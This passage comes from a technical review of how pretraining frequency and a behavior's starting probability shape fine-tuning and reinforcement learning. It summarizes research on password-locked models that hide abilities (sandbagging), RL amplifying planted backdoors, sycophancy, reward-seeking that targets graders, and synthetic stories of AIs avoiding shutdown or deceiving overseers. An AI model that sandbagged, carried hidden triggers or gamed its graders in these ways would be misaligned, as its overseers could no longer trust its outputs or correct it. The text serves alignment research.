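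### Eliciting and teaching

The calculation assumes that the model can already produce the behavior, so fine-tuning elicits it rather than teaches it. A test score from before fine-tuning can't always distinguish these cases, because a model that has an ability but doesn't use it may score as badly as one that lacks it.

One way to tell whether fine-tuning brings out an existing skill or teaches a new one is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew. Because so few parameters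 can store little of a new skill, most of what the fine-tuned models used must already have been in the pretrained model.

A second approach measures information. Encoding an answer to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer with a 1% probability takes 6.6 bits and one with a 0.01% probability takes 13.3. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the excess description length (EDL) of a fine-tuning run as

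$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode the $i$th training answer just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the average number of bits needed to encode an unseen answer using the finished model. The sum estimates how much the model learned that helps with new examples. If the training answers are random, the sum is near zero however long training lasts, because memorizing them doesn't help with new ones.

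Donoway and colleagues use simple examples to explain why elicitation can take so little data. "What is 2 + 2?" has several acceptable answers, including "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can already give all of them only needs to learn which kind the developer wants, and one example may be enough. Teaching a task with many separate parts can take far more data. If a task has 100 parts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average for every part to appear at least once. As the model learns the missing parts, the useful information it gains per example can rise for a while, which is one sign of teaching rather than elicitation.

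Measurements on real models fit this theory. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example are enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and instruction following. Controlled experiments indicated that a model's prior knowledge causes the difference.

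The clearest demonstrations use abilities that researchers hid on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a page of code.

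Demonstrations in one subject usually unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised performance above that model's own level but not to the hidden level, however many the researchers used.

These results show that a behavior's starting probability can be a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning is needed to bring it out. Without the password, a locked model is about as likely to solve a hard problem as the weak model it imitates. One demonstration could not have taught a model that weak to program. It was enough here because the locked model already had the ability, though ordinary prompts didn't reveal it.

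However, the hiding was artificial. The researchers had recently trained each model to perform well with the password, so the ability may have been easier to bring out than a naturally hidden one. They tested part of this concern with small networks on a toy task. Networks trained from scratch to hide an ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that learned to hide it during fine-tuning, though the total was still small. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) later compared several methods for bringing out hidden abilities and found that fine-tuning worked best. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) matched fine-tuning on eleven locked models by editing activations without changing any weights.

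Fine-tuning a model to flatter almost certainly elicits an ability it already has, since any competent base model can write a compliment. The same is true of much harmful compliance, and a few examples can undo a model's training to refuse. If a model can already produce two behaviors, a large difference in how often they appear in pretraining data may make only a small difference to how much fine-tuning each one needs. Frequency should matter more for a behavior with many parts that rarely appear together in the data, such as keeping up a consistent false story over a week of office work.

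### Surprising text spreads further

Rarity can also affect what else changes during fine-tuning. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts written by a language model. Each text contained one of 12 keywords: three colors, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true statements to randomly shuffled words. One text says that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion.

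The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, which meant 1,320 separate runs for each setup. The text filled one of the eight places in each training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row, while ordinary fine-tuning or pretraining data filled the rest. They then gave the model openings on the same theme that had nothing to do with the text, such as one about the color of sand, and calculated a priming score:

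$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over openings of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}$$

A score of 10 means the keyword became, on average, ten times as likely in places where it didn't belong. After training on the vermilion text, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. The effect was much weaker when the opening was about a different theme, such as jobs.

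Sun and colleagues then tested whether eight properties of the texts, measured before training, could predict the score. These included length, readability and how improbable the whole text was under the model. The best predictor was the probability the model gave to the keyword where it appeared. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the keyword tended to spread into unrelated answers, and above that level it spread very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It was already visible after the model had been trained on a text three times, with 20 batches between repetitions.

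The researchers tested whether low probability causes the spread by rewriting the 48 texts that had spread most, adding intermediate phrases that led up to the keyword. This kept the content but made the keyword much less surprising. The priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Rewriting a text also changes other things about it, but simple rewording reduced the spread less, which makes the causal explanation more convincing.

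These findings conflict with a simple frequency rule in two ways. First, the predictor was how well the keyword fitted its sentence, not how common the word is. The relationship appeared separately within the 110 texts for each keyword, which all share the same word and the same test openings, so differences in word frequency, such as that between "purple" and "vermilion", can't explain it. Second, the least expected statements affected unrelated answers the most, whereas a developer who assumed that rare things are harder to bring out might expect training on them to do little.

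The one-variable calculation suggests an explanation. Raising a keyword's probability from one in 100,000 to 50% takes a change of 11.5 in its log-odds, while raising it from one in ten takes 2.2. If part of this change carries over to other prompts, more surprising text should spread further. Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea over the first five training steps. The texts that PaLM 2 memorized faster also spread faster, as the idea predicts, but this was not true of Llama and Gemma. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

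They also found that discarding the largest 8% of the parameter updates reduced the priming score in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left memorization largely intact, so a model can learn a text without spreading it as much to other contexts.

These results all concern single words, and nobody has shown that a threshold of one in a thousand applies to lying or flattery. The score is also a ratio, so a word whose frequency rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 scores 100, although the model still hardly ever writes it.

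### Fine-tuning on little-known facts

Training on rare material can also make a model worse at using what it knows. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned Llama 7B on factual questions about countries, sports and occupations, where every answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One version of the training data used well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other used obscure ones. The test questions had different answers, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the three from training.

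The model trained on well-known subjects answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for the model trained on obscure ones, although every training answer in both sets was true. The base model answered 20.1% correctly with prompting alone, so even obscure examples helped. The advantage of training on well-known subjects was larger on less popular test questions. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about obscure people may therefore do better by training it on famous ones.

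The researchers' explanation is that the model can answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" either by recalling something about Wallock or by ignoring the name and guessing a typical occupation. If the model stored the fact only weakly, training reinforces guessing, and the model then also guesses about people whose facts it stored well. They proved that this can happen in a one-layer network, where training on weakly stored facts shifts attention from the name to the type of question. The Llama 7B model trained on obscure subjects did put less attention on the names.

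Pretraining frequency affects fine-tuning through how strongly the model stores each fact. In the one-layer network, under certain conditions, the guaranteed minimum strength grows in proportion to the number of times the fact appears. The researchers also varied the frequencies in a simulation in which the network saw every fact during pretraining. When some facts were far more common than others, the choice of fine-tuning examples greatly affected the results. This effect mostly disappeared when the frequencies were more even or pretraining lasted longer.

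Real benchmarks gave similar results. On history questions from MMLU, Mistral 7B scored 68.7% after fine-tuning on the half of the examples it knew best, 59.4% after fine-tuning on the other half, and 67.4% after fine-tuning on everything. The researchers couldn't count the facts in the model's training data, so they judged familiarity on these questions by the pretrained model's loss instead of by frequency.

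### Strengthening the usual form and the unusual one

Propensities are more like choices between two ways of phrasing a sentence than like factual recall. English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" and avoid "She donated the library the books", although "She gave the library the books" is fine. Linguists have proposed that people learn to avoid the unusual form because they keep hearing the usual one where the unusual one would also have worked, a process called statistical preemption.

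In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) first tested whether language models do the same. They compared 20 verbs that have a clear usual alternative with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. Llama 2 7B disfavored the unusual form by 2.36 bits per word in the first group and 0.91 in the second. The ratio of a verb's usual form to its unusual one also predicted the model's preferences much better than the verb's overall frequency did. If propensities work the same way, the share of comparable situations in which a behavior appears should predict more than a raw count of its appearances.

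Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, to change its preferences on ten verbs. They used 5,000 sentences for each condition and repeated every run with five random seeds. Before fine-tuning, the model preferred the usual form by a little over 0.9 bits per word.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Change in preference for the usual form (bits per word) |
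|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |

Strengthening the usual form had about two and a half times the effect of strengthening the unusual one. If the effects depended only on the change in frequencies, they should have been about the same size. The one-variable calculation predicts a larger effect for the unusual form, because the model assigns it a lower probability and each example of it should therefore produce a larger update.

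Guo and colleagues interpret the result as preemption, in which an established form suppresses its rival. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that pretraining already favored the usual form, so extra examples of it reinforced that preference while examples of the unusual form had to counter it. On either account, a common behavior would have an advantage that its starting log-odds don't capture. The result is therefore the most direct support in the SFT experiments for the idea that common behaviors are easier to strengthen.

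This is still weak support, because it comes from ten verbs in a very small model. Making the two forms equally frequent weakened the preference more than tripling the unusual form did, and neither explanation obviously accounts for that.

### Extractability as a rival predictor

The evidence so far suggests looking at how the model represents a behavior as well as how often the behavior occurs. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) did this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* for cases where the fine-tuning examples fit two different rules. They called a feature extractable if a simple classifier could easily read it from the model's internal representations. They measured this by the number of bits needed to communicate the feature's labels to someone who already had those representations, with fewer bits meaning a more extractable feature.

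Each experiment had a target feature that always gave the right answer and a spurious one that usually did. For example, the task might be to judge whether a verb agrees with its subject, using training data in which the correct sentences also tend to have a singular noun just before the verb. Only examples with the spurious feature but not the target showed that the spurious feature was unreliable, and the researchers varied how many of these the model saw.

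Models learned the right rule with little or no such evidence when the target was easy to extract relative to the spurious feature, but needed much more when it was hard to extract. Across 20 pairs of features, the correlation between relative extractability and average test performance was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. It was 0.14 for a simpler network without the same pretraining. The ratio of the two features' extractability also predicted behavior better than either feature's extractability alone.

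Fine-tuning data can leave it ambiguous whether a model should be truthful or sycophantic. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the user is always right. "Say what is true" and "say what the user believes" both fit every example, and only conversations in which the user is wrong would distinguish them. If the user's opinion is easier to extract than the truth, the model may learn to agree with users even though the fine-tuning data contains no flattery or errors. Counting sycophantic passages in the pretraining data would not reveal this risk, but measuring how easily the model can extract each feature might.

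Frequency probably affects extractability, as it does the representations of facts that Merullo and colleagues studied, but it can't be the whole explanation because some features are harder to compute than others. In one of Lovering and colleagues' experiments, a small network learned to classify sequences of ten numbers. It easily learned to detect whether a sequence contained a 1. But when the rule was that the first and last numbers matched, it kept relying on a spurious feature despite strong evidence against it. The study did not establish that extractability causes these differences. That would require making a feature easier to extract and then repeating the fine-tuning.

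## Reinforcement learning and behaviors that are rarely tried

RL trains only on the model's own attempts, so the scorer can't reward flattery until the model flatters. Rarity therefore slows RL much more than SFT. In the simplest case, a behavior that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as much training with RL, but less than twice as much with SFT. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in small models and found that they could estimate, before RL began, how likely it was to bring out a rare action.

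### Why rarity costs more

Suppose again that a model either flatters or doesn't, with probability $p$ and log-odds $z$. A scorer gives each flattering reply a reward of 1 and each candid reply a reward of 0. When the model flatters, training pushes $z$ up by $1-p$, just as an SFT example would. When the model is candid, the reward is zero and $z$ stays where it is. Only a share $p$ of the attempts are flattering, so the average push per attempt is

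$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)$$

Since $1/[p(1-p)] = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$, integrating from the starting value $z_0$ up to $z = 0$ gives the cost of reaching 50%:

$$t_{50} = e^{-z_0} - e^{z_0} - 2z_0$$

For a rare behavior the first term dominates, and it is almost exactly one divided by the starting probability.

| Starting probability | SFT cost to reach 50% | RL cost to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13.3 |
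| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.01% | 10.2 | 10,017 |
| 0.000001% | 19.4 | about 100 million |

With a learning rate of 0.1, RL takes about 1,080 attempts to reach 50% from 1%, and about 100,000 from 0.01%.

Nearly all of this training happens while the behavior is still rare. Of the 10,017 units RL needs when starting from 0.01%, about 9,900 go to raising the probability to 1%. SFT makes the same increase in 4.6 units, so a few demonstrations before RL could cancel a hundredfold difference in starting probability. RL depends on the behavior's probability when RL begins. Because developers usually do some SFT first, that probability may no longer have much to do with how common the behavior was in the pretraining text. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the alignment research group Geodesic, accordingly treats pretraining, midtraining and "warm-start" SFT together as the source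 of the starting point.

The calculation assumes that candor gets no reward. If it does get one, the push becomes $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the rewards for flattery and candor. The whole process takes ten times as long if flattery's reward is only 0.1 higher, and flattery becomes even rarer if candor's reward is higher.

Starting probability also affects which of several equally rewarded behaviors RL brings out. Suppose a model gushes in 1% of replies and expresses polite approval in 0.5%, and the scorer rewards both kinds of flattery equally. The model gushes twice as often, so RL reinforces gushing twice as often. By the time half of all replies are flattering, gushing is about eight times as common as polite approval, and by the time 99% are, it is about 70 times as common. Geodesic calls this kind of dynamic "rich-get-richer". A modest difference in the pretraining data could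 therefore become very large after RL, even if the scorer rewards both behaviors equally.

Language models have far more than three possible replies, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for them. The change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability, multiplied by a sum over the responses the model samples. That sum includes a term for how training on one response affects another. A response the model has never tried can therefore become more likely if it is closely enough related to one the model has tried.

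### The optimum under a penalty

With a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the average of $\ln(q/p_0)$, where $p_0$ and $q$ are a response's probabilities before and after RL. At the best trade-off, $R - \beta\ln(q/p_0)$ is the same for every response, which gives Li and Liu's formula, $q \propto p_0\,e^{R/\beta}$. With only flattery and candor to choose between, and a reward advantage of $\Delta R$ for flattery, it becomes

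$$z_{\text{final}} = z_0 + \frac{\Delta R}{\beta}$$

The optimum therefore shifts the log-odds of rare and common behaviors by the same amount. The size of the shift depends on $\beta$. With a reward advantage of 1 and $\beta = 0.25$, $z$ rises by 4, which takes flattery from 1% to 36% but from 0.01% to only 0.5%. Further training at these settings would not make the rarer behavior common. But Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give 0.04 as an example of the $\beta$ values common in RL with automatically checked answers. With that value and the same reward advantage, $z$ rises by 25, which takes a behavior from one in a billion to about 99%.

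A penalty of ordinary strength is thus little protection against a rare behavior that earns more reward, if training gets anywhere near the optimum. Getting there is the difficulty. With the penalty, the average push on $z$ is

$$p(1-p)\left[\Delta R - \beta(z - z_0)\right]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ remains, so the early stages are as slow as before. The penalty also weakens the push as $z$ rises. It does change what happens to equally rewarded behaviors. At the optimum, gushing would still be only twice as common as polite approval, because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same amount.

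### A puzzle world with a known starting point

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote all of the pretraining data themselves, as records of a simple text game, so that they could control how often a behavior appeared in it. Obstacles block the way out of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle, such as a key and a hammer beside a locked chest. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell from the message whether the lock has changed or the key failed by chance.

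If a share $\nu$ of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after $k$ failures of the key, is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^{k}}$$

When 5% of locks have changed, the probability $\pi$ that a particular lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. On the last move, the hammer succeeds with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds about 44%. A good player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

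The researchers generated 9 million games with a scripted player that switched with probability $\pi(k)$, and trained models of 10.7 million parameters on them from scratch. These base models copied the player closely. After two failures, they gave the hammer a probability of 56%.

The RL stage used GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model attempts the same problem several times and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that group. An attempt earned 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. If all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the group has no effect on the model. A standard run had 200 training steps of 512 attempts each, or 102,400 attempts.

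RL raised the probability of switching after two failures from 56% to 77%, but lowered it from 22% to 10% after one failure, when it is still too early to switch. So RL did not simply strengthen the more familiar move. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the base model and the best possible player.

In these games the base model already switched often. To make switching rare, the researchers mixed in games from a second player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times, too late to matter for the RL decisions. By changing the mixture, they could vary how often the games showed a switch after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. The hammer remained familiar because it was the normal choice for another obstacle. Only early switching became rare, so this is closer to changing a propensity than to removing knowledge.

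RL taught the model to switch in 21 of 30 runs at 1 in 23, in 10 of 30 at about 1 in 116, and in none of 90 at 1 in 232 or rarer. In those 90 runs, RL reduced the small probability that the base model had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

The calculation for flattery would not predict that decline. After two failures the hammer wins 57% of the time and the key about 35%, so on average, training should slightly favor the hammer. But that average includes a few lucky runs, and a typical run included very few hammer wins and a great many key wins. Training on the cases where persistence worked probably carried over to those where it didn't.

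Most runs also learned to switch tools for either all nine test obstacles or none of them. Of the 210 runs in this experiment, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. RL had apparently strengthened a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. The probability of a specific action in a specific situation can therefore be a misleading guide to whether RL will bring it out, because success in other situations may be enough.

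### Counting the groups that succeed

Whether a run succeeded at intermediate levels of rarity looked like chance, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found a quantity that predicted the odds. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. If $q_i$ is the chance that a single attempt at problem $i$ does so, and each group contains $N$ attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

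$$D = \sum_{\text{groups}} \left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right]$$

The researchers calculated $q_i$ from the base model before RL began. About 35 expected successful groups gave a run even odds of learning to switch. With about 10, one run in ten learned, and with about 80, nine in ten did. They fitted the curve

$$P(\text{learning}) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10}D}\right)$$

to 400 runs.

Suppose a developer can run 102,400 attempts. On 5% of the problems, the rare action is correct, and each attempt has a 1% chance of using it and succeeding. On the other problems, that chance is zero.

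| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups where the action can win | Chance that such a group succeeds | Expected successful groups | Predicted chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 3.9% | 50 | 69% |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 14.9% | 48 | 66% |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 92.4% | 18 | 23% |

The model should make about 51 winning attempts in every row. But with groups of 256, most of them fall in a group that already has a winner, and a second winner adds little. The experimental results were consistent with this. With the switch at its most frequent and the same total number of attempts, the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4, 9 of 10 with groups of 16, and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

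Showing the same problem again creates a new group and another chance of success. When the researchers gave the model each of the 400 problems eight times instead of once, still in groups of 256, the number of runs that learned to switch rose from 1 to all 10. Repetition helped more than the number of groups alone would predict, because the model improved on the repeated problems as it practiced them.

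The count also explains the 90 failed runs. At a rate of 1 in 232, the standard budget produced too few successful groups. With four and eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, compared with a prediction of 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula gives even odds at about 40 times the standard budget. When $q$ is small, a group's chance of success is close to $Nq$, so the required number of attempts grows in proportion to $1/q$. The flattery calculation has the same relationship, which here correctly predicted the outcome of an experiment.

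A developer who wants a rare behavior should therefore continue one run rather than divide a fixed budget into several fresh starts. With one long run, 9 of 10 seeds succeeded, compared with only 3 of 10 with eight short runs. This also matters for developers who want to avoid a rare behavior, because its absence in a short run is little evidence that it won't appear in a long one.

The researchers repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, with models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. In every case, the number of successful groups predicted the results better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. A strong penalty for moving away from the base model raised the number of successful groups needed by about half, while lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled it. The fitted curve failed to predict the results of some recipes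 outside the range used to fit it.

The figure of 35 is specific to this game and shouldn't be applied to flattery or lying. The models were tiny, their language had 108 words, and switching tools is only one kind of behavior. The researchers tried the puzzles on Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, but even the finished assistant won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they couldn't run the RL experiment on it. The principle should apply more widely than the number because it follows from how the algorithm compares attempts, which can't directly reward a behavior if no attempt in the group shows it.

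### Amplification of pretraining patterns

Research on larger models had already suggested that RL mostly amplifies behaviors the base model already has, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite several results from 2025. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues pretrained models on known data and found that RL converged on one of the output formats in that data. We would expect this from rich-get-richer dynamics, but a format may also become dominant because it produces more correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues found that RL amplifies reasoning habits that the base model already shows. Yue and colleagues found that RL improved a model's first answer but rarely enabled it to solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in many attempts. Theoretical work by Foster and colleagues links the computation RL needs for exploration to how often the base model produces a good response.

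*Echo Chamber* bears most directly on pretraining frequency because its experimenters knew what was in the models' pretraining data. The other two studies concern the base model's behavior, which is only indirect evidence of what the data contains.

The 2026 work qualifies the conclusion that RL only amplifies existing behaviors. In the puzzle world, whether RL strengthened the old habit or brought out a nearly absent one depended on how many successes the budget allowed. A finding that RL adds nothing new may therefore apply only to the budget used. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL also sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. Neither result shows that RL can reinforce an action that has no chance of occurring and no connection to any action that does occur.

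RL can also make a model produce text unlike anything common in its pretraining data. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studied the strange, apparently nonsensical wording that sometimes appears in models' written reasoning after RL. Koller proved that RL with automatically checked answers permits unlimited drift of this kind, whereas SFT does not. In experiments, the drift arose on new reasoning tasks where the target behavior could not be drawn out of the base model. In such cases, a developer may learn little about the text RL will produce by counting patterns in the pretraining data.

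RL is unlikely to have trouble finding sycophancy. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested already sided with the user on most opinion questions, so almost any group of attempts would include some agreement that a careless scorer could reward. But whether RL ever finds a sustained deception that requires many unusual choices could depend on how probable that deception is at the start.

### Why some traits spread from a low starting rate

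A behavior's starting probability affects how fast RL can change it, but the direction depends on whether it goes along with reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let $s$ be 1 for a response that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's overall rate $T$ is then

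$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

For a yes-or-no trait with a current rate of $p$, the covariance equals

$$p(1-p)\left(\bar{\omega}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\omega}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where the two averages are the growth factors of responses with and without the trait. The familiar factor $p(1-p)$ appears again. If responses with the trait grow by 10% more per step, a trait at 1% gains about 0.1 percentage points in the next step, and one at 50% gains 2.5.

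Under this equation, a trait can become more common even if the scorer doesn't reward it directly. If friendly replies happen to contain better answers, RL for correctness will make the model friendlier. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They demonstrated it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where the reward depended only on a response's quality. A trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. Its frequency could not change if none of the responses showed it.

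They then tested for a form of sycophancy in a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when it was suggested with how often the model chose that answer when a different wrong answer was suggested. After 100 training steps, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

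Every run began with the same model, so neither the pretraining data nor the starting probability can explain differences between the conditions. The conditions differed in how much reward the model got for agreeing with the user. The model had to answer with a single letter and no working, so following a suggestion that was right half the time was probably more reliable than its own arithmetic. This is closer to sensible reliance on a hint than to flattery, but a developer who rewarded only correct answers would still get a model that agrees with mistaken users.

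RL can make a very rare behavior common if the behavior earns enough extra reward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) found that a planted behavior rose from at most 0.2% before RL to between 40% and 98% afterwards on inputs like those used in training. The rate rose because the behavior earned more reward than the models' ordinary attempts.

Some traits may also have an advantage because they are useful in many situations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments. An important example is reward-seeking,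 in which a model works out what will score well and does that. Reward-seeking could help in almost every environment, unlike a trick that works only on one kind of programming task.

An extension of the flattery calculation shows how variety can make up for rarity. Suppose RL covers $m$ environments equally. In each one, a specialized strategy starts with probability $s$ and reward-seeking starts with probability $g$, and both earn full reward. Each specialized strategy receives a push only in its own environment, so its average push is proportional to $s/m$. Reward-seeking receives a push in all of them, proportional to $g$. Reward-seeking grows faster, and eventually dominates, if

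$$g > \frac{s}{m}$$

If the specialized strategies start at 1% and reward-seeking at 0.01%, reward-seeking dominates once there are more than 100 environments. *Physics of RL*, a post about a more detailed toy model, similarly reports that reward-seeking can start at a lower probability and still dominate if there is enough extra variety. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is approximately a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, as the inequality above would imply.

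A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that all of this depends on what the model learns in one environment carrying over to the others. If learning to seek a high score on programming tasks doesn't affect how the model handles medical questions, reward-seeking loses its advantage. The comment also suggests that thinking explicitly about reward could help a model discover better strategies, so reward-seeking might improve faster than competing behaviors even if it starts out less effective.

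*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the argument about exploration to motivations, meaning internal features that shape many of a model's responses. RL can evaluate only the motivations that are active during the model's attempts. Two models might give the same correct answer, one in the persona of someone trying to help and the other in that of someone trying to get a high score. RL could then strengthen a different persona in each, even though their answers were identical. Pretraining might make one persona more likely to be active, and counting correct answers would not reveal that difference.

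Evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose what the grader supposedly preferred. This method separates pleasing the grader from doing the task well, which ordinary tests usually can't do. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not replicate the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether the starting probability, the variety of training or something else explains the different results.

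## Experiments that change the pretraining data

The most direct way to test whether frequency matters is to pretrain the same model several times with different amounts of one behavior in the data, then fine-tune every version in the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did this for text about AI systems, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. Adding text about well-behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions much less often, and part of this effect remained after post-training. Adding text about misbehaving AI made them choose harmful actions slightly more often, but post-training reversed this effect.

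### Four versions of one model

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model used this data unfiltered. For the second, the researchers removed every document they identified as AI-related with a keyword list, and repeated other documents to replace them. This removed 9.3% of pretraining documents and 7.9% of midtraining documents. The list was deliberately broad, so it removed neutral text about AI, such as technical pages that mentioned neural networks, as well as alarming text, such as stories about killer robots.

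The other two versions kept the unfiltered data and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. Language models wrote thousands of these documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, for each of 2,671 test scenarios. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Each document shows an AI facing a choice similar to the one in its scenario. In the documents for one version, the AI chooses the misaligned action, which typically helps it gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive its overseers. In the documents for the other version, the AI considers that action and rejects it.

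The test presents each scenario as a question with two options and measures how often the model picks the misaligned one. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
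| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% |

These results show that pretraining text about AI can change how a base model answers when a prompt says the model is an AI. The effect of the alignment text, but not of the misalignment text, carried over to questions that the synthetic documents didn't cover.

The amount of added text doesn't determine the size of the effect. The two synthetic sets were about equally large, but the alignment text lowered the log-odds of a misaligned choice by about 2.1, while the misalignment text raised them by about 0.25. If the model copied the proportions in its training text, a 45% rate of misaligned choices would mean that the relevant text was almost evenly balanced. Adding the same amount to either side should then have had roughly equal and opposite effects.

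The timing of the documents mattered more than their number. Tice and colleagues trained further versions that received the synthetic text only in midtraining or only in a short extra stage afterwards, with about a tenth as much of it. Misalignment text raised the rate to 67% when added in midtraining and 74% when added afterwards, compared with 51% when spread throughout. Alignment text lowered it to 6% and 1%, respectively. Ranking these models by the number of such documents in the whole corpus would have put them in the wrong order.

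Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about specific high-stakes choices. This may be because many of the words in fiction describe scenery and plot, or because the other documents closely resembled the test. The alignment documents also had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness, so their influence seems to have been fairly specific to the situations they described.

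### The same models after post-training

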